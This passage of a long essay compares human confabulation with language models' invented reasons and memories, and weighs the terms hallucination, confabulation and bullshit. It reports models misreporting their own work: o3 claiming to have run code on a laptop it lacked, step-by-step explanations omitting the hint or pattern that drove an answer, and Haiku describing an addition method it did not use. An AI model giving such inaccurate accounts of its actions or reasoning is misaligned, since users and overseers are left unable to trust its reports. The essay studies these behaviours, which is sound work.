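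This explains well why people answer at all when they could say "I don't know". But it could be compatible with the observer theory, because Keeling allows that the wish may work by biasing the inferences people make about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson could then be right about where people get the reasons they give. Keeling also concedes that nobody has directly tested whether people invent good reasons more readily for themselves than for others.

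Keeling argues that the felt obligation is probably real, and that this supports the view that we have a distinctive way of knowing our reasons. On that view, someone who works out what to believe by considering the evidence thereby knows why she believes it. This is more convincing for considered beliefs than for choosing stockings. People may also feel obliged to know their reasons even though they often can't. Keeling accepts that self-knowledge may be no more reliable than knowledge of other people, even if we get it in a different way.

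Bortolotti gives the sceptics a narrower reply: being wrong about the causes of a choice need not make someone wrong about the choice itself. Roberto does not know why he chose the stockings, but he knows which pair he chose and that he prefers it. Choice blindness is harder to reconcile with this reply, because the participants also seemed to be wrong about which face they had picked. Bortolotti sets the dispute over choice blindness aside, noting that some interpretations avoid this conclusion.

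### Can an invented reason be useful?

Bortolotti also argues that invented reasons can help people gain knowledge. She imagines a company director who hires Tim over Arya and says that Tim was more confident and more experienced. In fact the two were equal, and the director chose Tim because of unconscious bias. The explanation has obvious drawbacks, since it hides the bias and leads the director to believe further falsehoods, such as that Arya has less experience.

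But the director also continues to see herself as someone who chooses for reasons. Bortolotti cites research suggesting that people who see themselves as competent and consistent are more persistent and solve problems better. In one study, graduates who played down how much their job preferences had changed had more success getting desirable offers. Stating a reason also gives other people something to challenge. A colleague who is told that Tim has more experience can check the applications, but she has less to check if she is told "I just preferred him."

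Elly Vintiadis objects that a victim of domestic violence may excuse her partner by saying that he was drunk or that all couples fight. These excuses may preserve her sense of control, but nobody will challenge them where people regard such violence as normal. Bortolotti replies in a blog post that irrational beliefs only have the potential for such benefits, and that whether a person gains them depends on their circumstances.

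The reply is fair, but the thesis that remains is modest. Most of the evidence Bortolotti cites concerns people who think well of themselves or regard their preferences as stable, and it doesn't isolate the effect of inventing a reason for a particular choice. She also admits that "I don't know" may invite discussion just as well if listeners take it to mean that there is still an answer to find. The director might have done better to say "I don't know" and reread the applications.

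### The reason a model names

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested models on choices whose causes the researchers could estimate. In a typical problem, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking it. Every choice involved a trade-off. The model had to pick the drug that would give the best outcome over five years and name the most important attribute, in a reply such as "A. Safety." Other problems concerned public policies and software. Freedman and Toni tested four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning.

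They fitted a simple formula to each model's choices on 400 problems:

logit P(choose A) = β₀ + Σ β_f × d_f

Here d_f is how many levels better A is than B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight the model gives that attribute. Each attribute contributes β_f × d_f to the total. Suppose the weight is 1.5 for efficacy and 1 for safety, and β₀ is zero. If A is one level better on efficacy, B is two levels better on safety, and the drugs are otherwise equal, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The model should then choose A about 38 per cent of the time, so the formula predicts B. Safety is the inferred driver of this choice, although the model generally gives more weight to efficacy.

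On 100 new problems, the formulas correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices. But the attribute the model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0 per cent of the time. This figure somewhat exaggerates the mismatch. When the formula predicts the wrong option, its driver favours that option, so a model that names an advantage of the option it actually chose can't match. If there are no matches in those cases, the rate among correctly predicted choices is

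0.610 / 0.804 ≈ 0.76

That still may not be very impressive. Someone who knew only which option the model had chosen, and named one of its advantages at random, would often be right too, because many options have only one advantage. If all combinations of levels are equally likely, 56 per cent of the options in such problems, chosen or not, have only one.

Close calls explain some of the remaining mismatches. Freedman and Toni sorted the choices by the gap between the two largest contributions in favour of the chosen option. The models named an attribute other than the driver in 42 per cent of choices where the gap was smallest and 11 per cent where it was largest. They also rarely named an irrelevant attribute. When the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, the models gave that as their reason in at most 0.3 per cent of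 cases.

To test which attribute mattered more, the researchers took 314 cases in which the named reason and the inferred driver differed, and removed one or the other from the problem. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59 per cent of cases, and removing the named reason changed it in 36 per cent. So the inferred driver was usually the better indicator of what influenced the model's choice. The named reason may have mattered too, but two of a model's choices also disagreed about 27 per cent of the time when the researchers only repeated a problem or changed the order of the attributes or of the two options.

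A further test resembles Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers. In a fresh conversation, the researchers showed the same model a problem and asked it to score how decisive each attribute was, without making a choice. The highest-scoring attribute matched the inferred driver 61.3 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the reason a model gave for its own choice. Making the choice apparently gave the model no advantage in explaining it. The comparison is imperfect because a second run of the same model has the same parameters, while an outside observer has a different brain from the chooser. Still, the result means that the models' explanations in this experiment are not evidence of access to the particular process that led to a choice.

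Extended reasoning made the reasons models named match the factors that drove their choices more closely in three of the four families, on every kind of problem, but it lowered the match in the fourth, Ministral. When a model first works through a problem in writing, a reason it writes down may guide its choice, so naming that reason afterwards is closer to repeating what it wrote than to explaining the choice.

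### Leaving out the real reason

Failing to mention a cause is different from making one up. A woman who says she took a job for the salary, and doesn't mention the short commute, may be telling the truth about the salary. By Hirstein's definition, she confabulates only if she makes an ill-grounded claim, such as that the salary was all that mattered. The shoppers not only left out the position of the stockings but also gave another reason instead.

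Two studies that Freedman and Toni cite show that models' explanations often omit a cause of their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models then became more likely to answer "(A)" to a new question, and wrote step-by-step arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about a quarter of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

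These results clearly show omission. Whether the models also invented their stated reasons depends on whether those reasons affected their answers. In Turpin's experiment, a model that argued for "(A)" on the merits, when it would have answered differently without the pattern, was probably inventing its reasons, as Roberto did. But a hint may also lead a model to find an argument that then does affect its answer, much as a glance at the answer key can help a student see how to solve a problem.

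### Choices and actions that never happened

In choice blindness, people explain a choice they did not make. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a language model explains a choice nobody made. The researchers showed the model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. When they later asked for its choice, its answers across runs were spread over all ten. The model had made no choice before it answered, because every run reached that point with the same text and therefore the same internal state, and only the random selection of the next token determined the number. Once the model had given a number, its later preferences followed that number about 99 per cent of the time, and its explanations supported it.

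The researchers then repeated the game with a choice written into the model's text and labelled as secret. The model assigned about 99.9 per cent of its answer probability to that choice. In a related test, two models recovered the chosen item in all 160 cases. When the text also contained a reason for the choice, the model gave that reason. So the same kind of question can lead to a report or an invention, depending on whether the model has anything to report. In the first version there was no secret choice, so the reason the model gave could not have led to one.

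The choice-blindness trick is harder to interpret when repeated directly with models. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes such a test on fifteen models. A model chose the better of two replies, and the experimenter then thanked it for preferring the other. Johansson's participants had to remember which face they had chosen, but the model's original answer remained in the conversation for it to read. Catching the swap therefore doesn't prove introspection. A model might also accept the swap merely out of politeness, so the researchers added a condition in which the experimenter described the choice correctly but pressed the model to reconsider.

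Models treat an answer differently if they take it to be their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model tended to stick to its first answer when it could see that answer. This tendency disappeared when the researchers told the model that the answer came from a different model. It then changed its mind 33.2 per cent of the time when it could see the answer and 31.3 per cent when it could not. The model seems to have relied on a label to tell whose answer it was.

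Models also describe actions they never performed. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it said it had run the code on a laptop, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results into its answer. Such a claim is easier to refute than an invented reason, because the model had no laptop and the conversation record shows every tool it used. It resembles C's year with the aircraft more than the stockings, because it concerns what happened rather than why.

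Transluce suggested that one cause might be that o3 wrote private reasoning before answering but had no access to it in later turns. When a user asked how it had reached an earlier result, the model had no record of the process. People who describe how they did a calculation often mention a computer, so a plausible continuation would mention one too. If this explanation is right, o3 was in a position rather like that of the patient with the shovel, because it had access to a result it had produced but not to how it had produced it.

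### Changing the inner state

The research that traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals also traced how it adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the sum, while another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they yield 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

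That is a correct way to add, but it isn't what Haiku did. The explanation closely fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory because it comes from the surrounding culture. Haiku learned to explain addition from people's descriptions, but it learned to add through training that adjusted its parameters until its answers were right, and nothing in that training required its explanation to match its method. Like Swati, Haiku may have been justifying the answer more than describing its origin, but a user who asked how it got the answer would be misled either way.

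Other experiments at Anthropic in 2025 produced better evidence that models can sometimes report an inner state. Researchers recorded the pattern of activity for a concept, added it to a model's activity in an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The most successful models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials under the best conditions, and they hardly ever claimed to notice one when the researchers had injected nothing. In successful trials, they reported an injected thought before writing any word related to the concept, so neither they nor an observer could have inferred it from the conversation.

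Another experiment was closer to choice blindness. The researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. An observer could have said the same from the text alone, because the word didn't fit. But when the researchers also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the reply, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal state.

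In that last case, the model seems to have been reporting and inventing at once. Its claim to have intended the word was based on a real, though planted, inner state, but its explanation of why the word had come to mind was probably invented. The success rate was low even under favourable conditions, and later models may do better or worse. Being able to notice a planted concept also doesn't mean a model knows why it preferred a drug, just as someone can notice a headache without knowing what caused it. To test whether it knows, researchers would have to change the weight it gives to safety by intervening inside the model, without altering anything it can read, and see whether the reason it gives changes too.

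## Does the comparison with human confabulation hold?

When Claude made up a reason for having written "bread", it did much the same as the shoppers who praised the knit of their stockings. C's year with the aircraft and the *Varghese* case also look similar on the surface. Writers disagree about whether these similarities justify using the same word for people and models. Some prefer "hallucination" or "bullshit" for a model's inventions, and others reject any term from human psychology.

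### Three borrowed words

The term "hallucination" came first. According to Bergstrom and Ogbunu's *ChatGPT isn't 'hallucinating.' It's bullshitting*, researchers in language processing and image enhancement were using it in the 1980s, and it spread in 2015 with articles about DeepDream, a Google program that made dreamlike pictures. The word was not always a criticism. *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) lists the design of new proteins among the uses where hallucinated output could be valuable. By 2023, "hallucination" had become the usual word for chatbots' false statements. OpenAI used it in its technical report on GPT-4 and acknowledged in a footnote that the term might make the model seem human.

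In April 2023, the journalist Benj Edwards proposed replacing the term "hallucination" with "confabulation" because he saw "a creative gap-filling principle at work" in ChatGPT. Bergstrom and Ogbunu proposed "bullshitting" the same month.

### The case for "confabulation"

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, like Roscoe, object to the term "hallucination" because a language model has no senses. They think a model is more like a confabulating patient, who makes something up without recognising that it is wrong. They admit that "confabulation" is less familiar and less vivid, but think it has the advantage of not implying consciousness.

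That advantage depends on the definition. "Confabulation" does not treat the error as something the machine perceived, but Hirstein's definition requires a belief, and Robins's requires a state of seeming to remember. Using the word in either sense therefore still assumes a good deal about the machine's mind.

Smith and colleagues also hope that the word "confabulation" will suggest better designs. Confabulation often goes with damage to the right side of the brain, and on their account the left side then produces confident speech with little regard to context. They compare current models to the left hemisphere in such patients, and a person who reviews a model's output to a working right hemisphere. The comparison fits some patients who deny that they are paralysed, but not the woman with the suitcase, since Schnider traces confabulations like hers to the orbitofrontal cortex. The need for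 someone to check a chatbot's work is also obvious without the neuroanatomy.

Their suggestion that models probably invent things because the output is random is also doubtful. Randomness explains why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, but a program that always picked the most likely date would still give a date, and it would be the same one every time.

De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) make a more careful comparison in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*. They hold that people and models are alike mainly in observable behaviour, and that the mechanisms are "fundamentally different". They find that the answers of both depend heavily on how a question is worded. Eyewitnesses who hear that two cars "smashed" into each other may remember broken glass that was never there, and a model asked to "Explain why vaccines cause autism" is more likely to go along with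 the false premise. Both may also answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

These likenesses are real, but the human errors in each comparison come from healthy people. People fall for the Moses question even though they know that it was Noah. De Boer and colleagues conclude that models' errors often resemble pathological mistakes more than everyday ones, but their own examples suggest the opposite.

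They also describe the shared behaviour as "gap-filling and coherence-seeking", which fits DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays better than it fits patients, most of whom admit they don't know when asked about random dates. Part of the comparison is therefore with a popular but inaccurate picture of the illness.

Most usefully, de Boer and colleagues do not count an answer as a confabulation when the model is repeating an error from its training text. They call such a model "simply misinformed". The philosophers' definitions give the same result in the case of the composer whose birthday most reference works get wrong. The exclusion also means that nobody can tell from a false answer alone whether a model confabulated, so similar behaviour cannot be the whole test even for de Boer and colleagues.

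De Boer and colleagues would reserve the term "hallucination" for speech recognition. Whisper, an OpenAI speech-to-text system, sometimes writes down words that nobody spoke, especially when a recording contains silence or unclear speech. Similarly, people with hearing loss are more likely to hear voices that aren't there. Whisper has a sound signal to misinterpret, but it doesn't hear anything, so de Boer and colleagues call the analogy functional.

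### Three objections

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words. They start from conceptual metaphor theory, which George Lakoff and Mark Johnson introduced in 1980. On this theory, a metaphor helps us understand one thing, the target, by applying to it what we know about another, the source. For example, "I'm a little rusty today" describes a mind as if it were a machine. Pantsar and Fabry add that a metaphor can fail if the source and target are too different, if nobody can say which features of one correspond to which features of the other, or if the source is itself unclear.

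Pantsar and Fabry think the term "hallucination" fails for three reasons: scholars define it in different ways, chatbots have no conscious perceptions, and perceiving is the wrong kind of process to compare with producing sentences. "Confabulation" avoids the last problem, since a confabulating patient also produces sentences, but they raise three other objections to it.

Pantsar and Fabry first object that the human concept of confabulation is unclear, because scholars apply the word to memories, reasons and denials of illness, and cannot agree on a definition. Hirstein, Bernecker and Michaelian do disagree about it, but people can dispute the borders of a concept and still agree about the central cases, and almost everyone counts C as a confabulator. A writer can also state which definition she is using, and Pantsar and Fabry accept that limiting the word to memory would remove the ambiguity.

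The terms Pantsar and Fabry suggest instead, such as "inaccurate" and "wrong", are clearer, but they classify claims only by whether they are true. They cover both the composer's birthday, which the model copied from bad sources, and the first dentist's, which it made up. They leave out the second dentist's, which it also made up but got right by chance. "Unsupported" would group the two invented birthdays and exclude the copied one, without referring to minds. This seems a better version of their proposal, and it is difficult to answer. "Confabulation" is worth using only if it adds something to "unsupported", such as the idea that a check should have stopped the claim and didn't.

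The second objection is that chatbots have no personal past to misremember. Pantsar and Fabry use Robins's definition of mnemonic confabulation and say that, as far as they know, chatbots do not live through events that they could later seem to remember. If they are right, neither *Varghese* nor any birthday that DeepSeek-V3 invented was a mnemonic confabulation.

But this objection does not apply to broad confabulation, since a model that says it chose a drug for its safety is not trying to recall an event. Even for memory, the objection is now weaker. When o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop, it made a false claim about a particular event in its own past, at least in a thin sense of "past". De Boer and colleagues note that newer chatbots can also keep some information about a user between conversations. Still, using a stored note is more like reading a diary than remembering, so an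 error there may be closer to what Robins calls relearning, or to relearning from an inaccurate diary.

In their third objection, Pantsar and Fabry describe an emerging consensus that a key purpose of human confabulation is to make sense of events that matter to the person confabulating, largely unconsciously and in conversation with others. They see no evidence that chatbots do anything like this.

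The claim fits Bortolotti's company director, who sees herself as someone who chooses for reasons, much better than it fits the woman who set off to feed a baby who had grown up decades before. Schnider explains the woman's kind of confabulation by a missing brain signal and gives it no purpose, and none of the definitions by Hirstein, Bernecker, Michaelian or Robins mentions one. If making sense of one's life were essential to confabulation, many of the standard patients might not count as confabulating.

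The objection does, however, identify a real difference in content. Fotopoulou found that patients' confabulations tend to portray their own circumstances as better than they are. ChatGPT's inventions made Schwartz's circumstances look better, since he had asked for decisions that supported his argument. As far as anyone can tell, a chatbot has no circumstances of its own to improve, so any wishes that shape its inventions are probably the user's.

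### Is it a metaphor at all?

Pantsar and Fabry assume that few if any writers mean "confabulation" literally when they apply it to language models. That is probably true of journalists, but a writer who defines the word can use it literally. If confabulation is producing an ill-grounded answer and failing to reject it, then a system either does this or doesn't, whatever it is made of. Pantsar and Fabry mention that AI researchers borrowed "neuron" from brain science. Among engineers, "neuron" is now a technical term with its own definition, and "confabulation" could become one too.

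Readers may not know the technical definition. Pantsar and Fabry worry that people who hear such words may credit a chatbot with real beliefs or feelings, and trust its advice on emotional matters as they would a friend's. Researchers could test this by telling different groups of readers that a chatbot had hallucinated, confabulated or given an unsupported answer, and then asking how far each group would rely on it.

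Pantsar and Fabry dropped "confabulating" from the abstract when they published the paper in *Synthese* in 2026. The 2024 preprint's abstract named three metaphors, while the published one names only hallucinating and bullshitting, as the "two most popular metaphors". This does not show that they now accept "confabulation", because the new wording is about popularity, and even the preprint described the word as less common than "hallucination". But anyone who cites the three objections should cite the preprint for them.

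### The rival account: bullshit

Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to the truth, whereas a liar wants to lead people away from it. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied the idea to ChatGPT in 2024. They distinguish hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which is produced without that intention. Humphries explains the distinction in a recording, *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*.

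Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit runs as follows:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it has none.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth.
3. If it has some, they are to produce convincing, humanlike text, because that is what its makers designed it to do.
4. So in either case it is indifferent to whether what it says is true.

They also argue, more tentatively, that ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit. Its function is to seem like a person in conversation, and if that function counts as an intention, ChatGPT intends to mislead us about what it is.

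Step 2 would make even a stone indifferent to the truth, since a stone does not intend to tell it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater see this problem and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a stone, produces text that looks like a statement of fact. But so does a faulty departure board, and it would be strange to call the board indifferent. Mácha's point that a bullshitter could choose to respect the truth applies here too.

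Step 3 was more plausible for the earliest chatbots. Hicks, Humphries and Slater themselves suggest that a system gets its functions from the process that selected its behaviour, as natural selection gives hearts the function of pumping blood. Many developers now train models by rewarding correct answers that a computer can check. By that reasoning, accuracy is one of those models' functions, at least for the kinds of question used in training.

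Pantsar and Fabry object to applying either kind of bullshit to ChatGPT. They say that the hard kind requires the chatbot to have intentions, and that it is not enough that we can describe it as having them. Appealing to its designers' aims, they add, changes the subject, and there is no evidence that OpenAI's developers set out to deceive anyone. These points seem right. Their objection that the soft kind credits ChatGPT with an "agenda" is less convincing, since a system with no agenda trivially has no intention to mislead people about one.

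Hicks, Humphries and Slater object to the word "confabulation" because they think it suggests that something exceptional happens when ChatGPT gets a fact wrong, when it predicts the next token in the same way every time. They therefore say, in the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when what it says is true.

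Hicks, Humphries and Slater object that a language model produces true and false outputs in the same way. This works against defining confabulation as false output, but not against defining it as output with poor grounds, since that definition also covers lucky guesses. The objection is also true only at one level of description. The program picks every token in the same way, but inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, different features were active for Michael Jordan and for the unknown Michael Batkin. If we call every output bullshit, we can't use the word to distinguish an answer about Marie Curie's birthday from one about an obscure dentist's. A lawyer who needs to know which citations to check would learn only that she should check them all, though Hicks, Humphries and Slater would probably welcome that result.

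One practical reason they prefer their word is that talk of hallucinating machines may shift blame away from the people who build and use them. Judge Castel fined the lawyers without needing a special word for what ChatGPT had done, but a company might find it convenient to say that its product hallucinated.

Other writers have looked for a middle position. In 2025 the journal that published the bullshit paper ran a reply defending metaphors such as confabulation. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that a model can bullshit, meaning it can answer a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But she thinks a model with suitable guardrails need not do so, and that whether a model bullshits depends on its particular make-up, as it does with human speakers. Wyatt, in *Output first*, proposes ignoring the speaker's attitude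 and judging only the quality of the output. That would be simpler, but it gives up the distinction between a speaker who checks badly and one who doesn't check.

### Not caring or failing to check

Experiments could help settle Fisher's version of the dispute. If models are indifferent in her sense, nothing assesses an answer before the model gives it, whereas if their monitoring fails, there is an assessment, but it is either wrong or correct with too little influence on the output.

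One test is to alter the internal signals that distinguish known from unknown things and see whether the answers change. An indifferent system's answers should stay the same. Haiku's answers changed, which suggests that it has a check for whether it knows something, and that this check can fail. GPT-5 looked more indifferent when it answered questions about videos.

Another test would vary what the user hopes to hear and keep the evidence the same. Suppose a lawyer asks whether any court has paused the time limit under the Montreal Convention because of a bankruptcy. In half the prompts she says she needs such a case, and in the other half she says she hopes there is none. A speaker who wants only to satisfy the listener should invent a case much more often when she says she needs one. A speaker with a poor check should invent one about equally often in both halves, since the information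 available to the check is the same.

The second test would not be decisive alone, because leading questions also influence sincere people. We could learn more by combining it with the first. If the user's hopes changed the answer but not the internal signal, the signal would be available and something else would be overriding it, which would favour indifference. If the hopes changed the signal too, the model would seem more like an eyewitness who has come to remember broken glass.

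Bullshitters and confabulators can both fail to check their answers when they are able to, so this failure alone does not distinguish them. Nobody thinks the patients in Granada were indifferent to the truth, and they differ from bullshitters because they kept checking after treatment without a reminder. A model that started inventing answers again as soon as the instruction to check was removed would be more like Frankfurt's bullshitter.

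### People and models side by side

Most of the comparisons so far set a study of people beside one of models. Sui and colleagues tried to compare the two more directly. They define confabulation as an impulse to tell a coherent story even when some details are missing, and argue that it is a valuable ability that models share with people. If so, a model's inventions should be more story-like than its true statements.

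They used three existing collections of replies from conversations, in which each reply already had a label for whether it was truthful. A separate language model, trained to recognise stories on Reddit, then gave every reply a score from 0 to 1 for "narrativity", or how much it resembled a story. The average scores were:

| Collection | Who wrote the invented replies | Invented | Partly invented | Truthful |
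|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | none | 0.638 |

The invented replies scored highest in every collection, but the table is weak evidence for a claim about language models. People wrote all the original replies in FaithDial, the largest source of replies labelled partly or wholly invented. The difference is smallest in HaluEval, the only collection whose inventions all came from a model. The study also does not compare human confabulations with a model's, because nobody in these collections was a patient or had been shown to confabulate.

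The effect is also weak. Sui and colleagues fitted this formula to 43,842 replies, counting partly invented ones as invented:

logit P(invented) = 0.368 + 0.631 × narrativity

The formula gives a 67 per cent chance that a reply is invented if its narrativity is 0.52, about the average for truthful replies in FaithDial, and a 68 per cent chance if it is 0.62, the average for invented replies. Replies with higher narrativity also tended to score higher for coherence, but narrativity explained almost none of the variation in those scores (a pseudo-R² of 0.004, where 1 would be a perfect fit). With tens of thousands of replies, even a tiny association is statistically significant.

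Sui and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that narrativity causes coherence, or that users benefit from story-like inventions. Their finding also does not answer Pantsar and Fabry's third objection. People use stories to make sense of their lives, but a model trained on people's stories will produce story-like text whether or not it is making sense of anything.

In *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation in Humans and LLMs*, Šardi and Repovš (2025) describe a project in Ljubljana that would give people and models parallel tasks. They want to extend word-list experiments on false memory from recently learned lists to long-term memory, using ambiguous or misleading cues that a careful person would have to check. They plan to record people's accuracy, reaction times and mental effort, and to adapt the prompts for models. They expect models to confabulate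 more as the prompts become vaguer, but have not yet reported results.

The design is promising because it concerns checking, where theories of human confabulation and studies of models overlap. But it may measure something other than confabulation, since Robins does not count the original word-list error as confabulation, and false words in Schnider's list test did not predict which patients would act on their confabulations. A similar error rate in people and models would therefore be weak evidence that the comparison holds. The evidence would be stronger if the same change, such as a warning that some cues are misleading, reduced errors in both on the same kinds of question.

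On present evidence, the comparison holds better for invented reasons than for invented memories. A healthy shopper and a model that explains its choice of drug both have undamaged systems, and both give the sort of reason that an observer would guess. Neither needs a lost past for the comparison to work. C and *Varghese* are further apart, because C's story came from a damaged memory of his own life. The remaining likenesses and differences vary from one feature to the next:

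| Feature | People who confabulate | Language models | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific answers without adequate grounds | Yes, though patients often admit ignorance of random dates | Yes, on any subject, but less when the prompt invites "I don't know" | Largely |
| Real material in the wrong place | Common in patients' stories | Common, as in *Varghese* | Yes |
| Effect of leading questions | More false details | More false answers | Yes |
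| Invented reasons for choices | Plausible reasons that an observer might also guess | The same, in several experiments | Largely |
| Intention to deceive | None | None shown in ordinary inventions | Probably |
| Belief in the claim | Usually sincere, sometimes not acted on | Varies, and an invention may change with every attempt | Partly |
| Failure of checking | A warning signal is missing, or the person doesn't check | A refusal is wrongly switched off, or a usable signal has no effect | Partly |
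| Response to contradiction | Patients tend to keep their stories | Models often give way, even when they are right | No |
| Whose wishes shape the content | Often the speaker's own | Probably the user's | No |
| Personal past | Yes, and patients' stories rearrange it | None, apart from the conversation and any stored notes | No |
| Underlying cause | Brain damage in patients, limited self-knowledge in healthy people | Training that rewards likely text and often rewards guessing | No |
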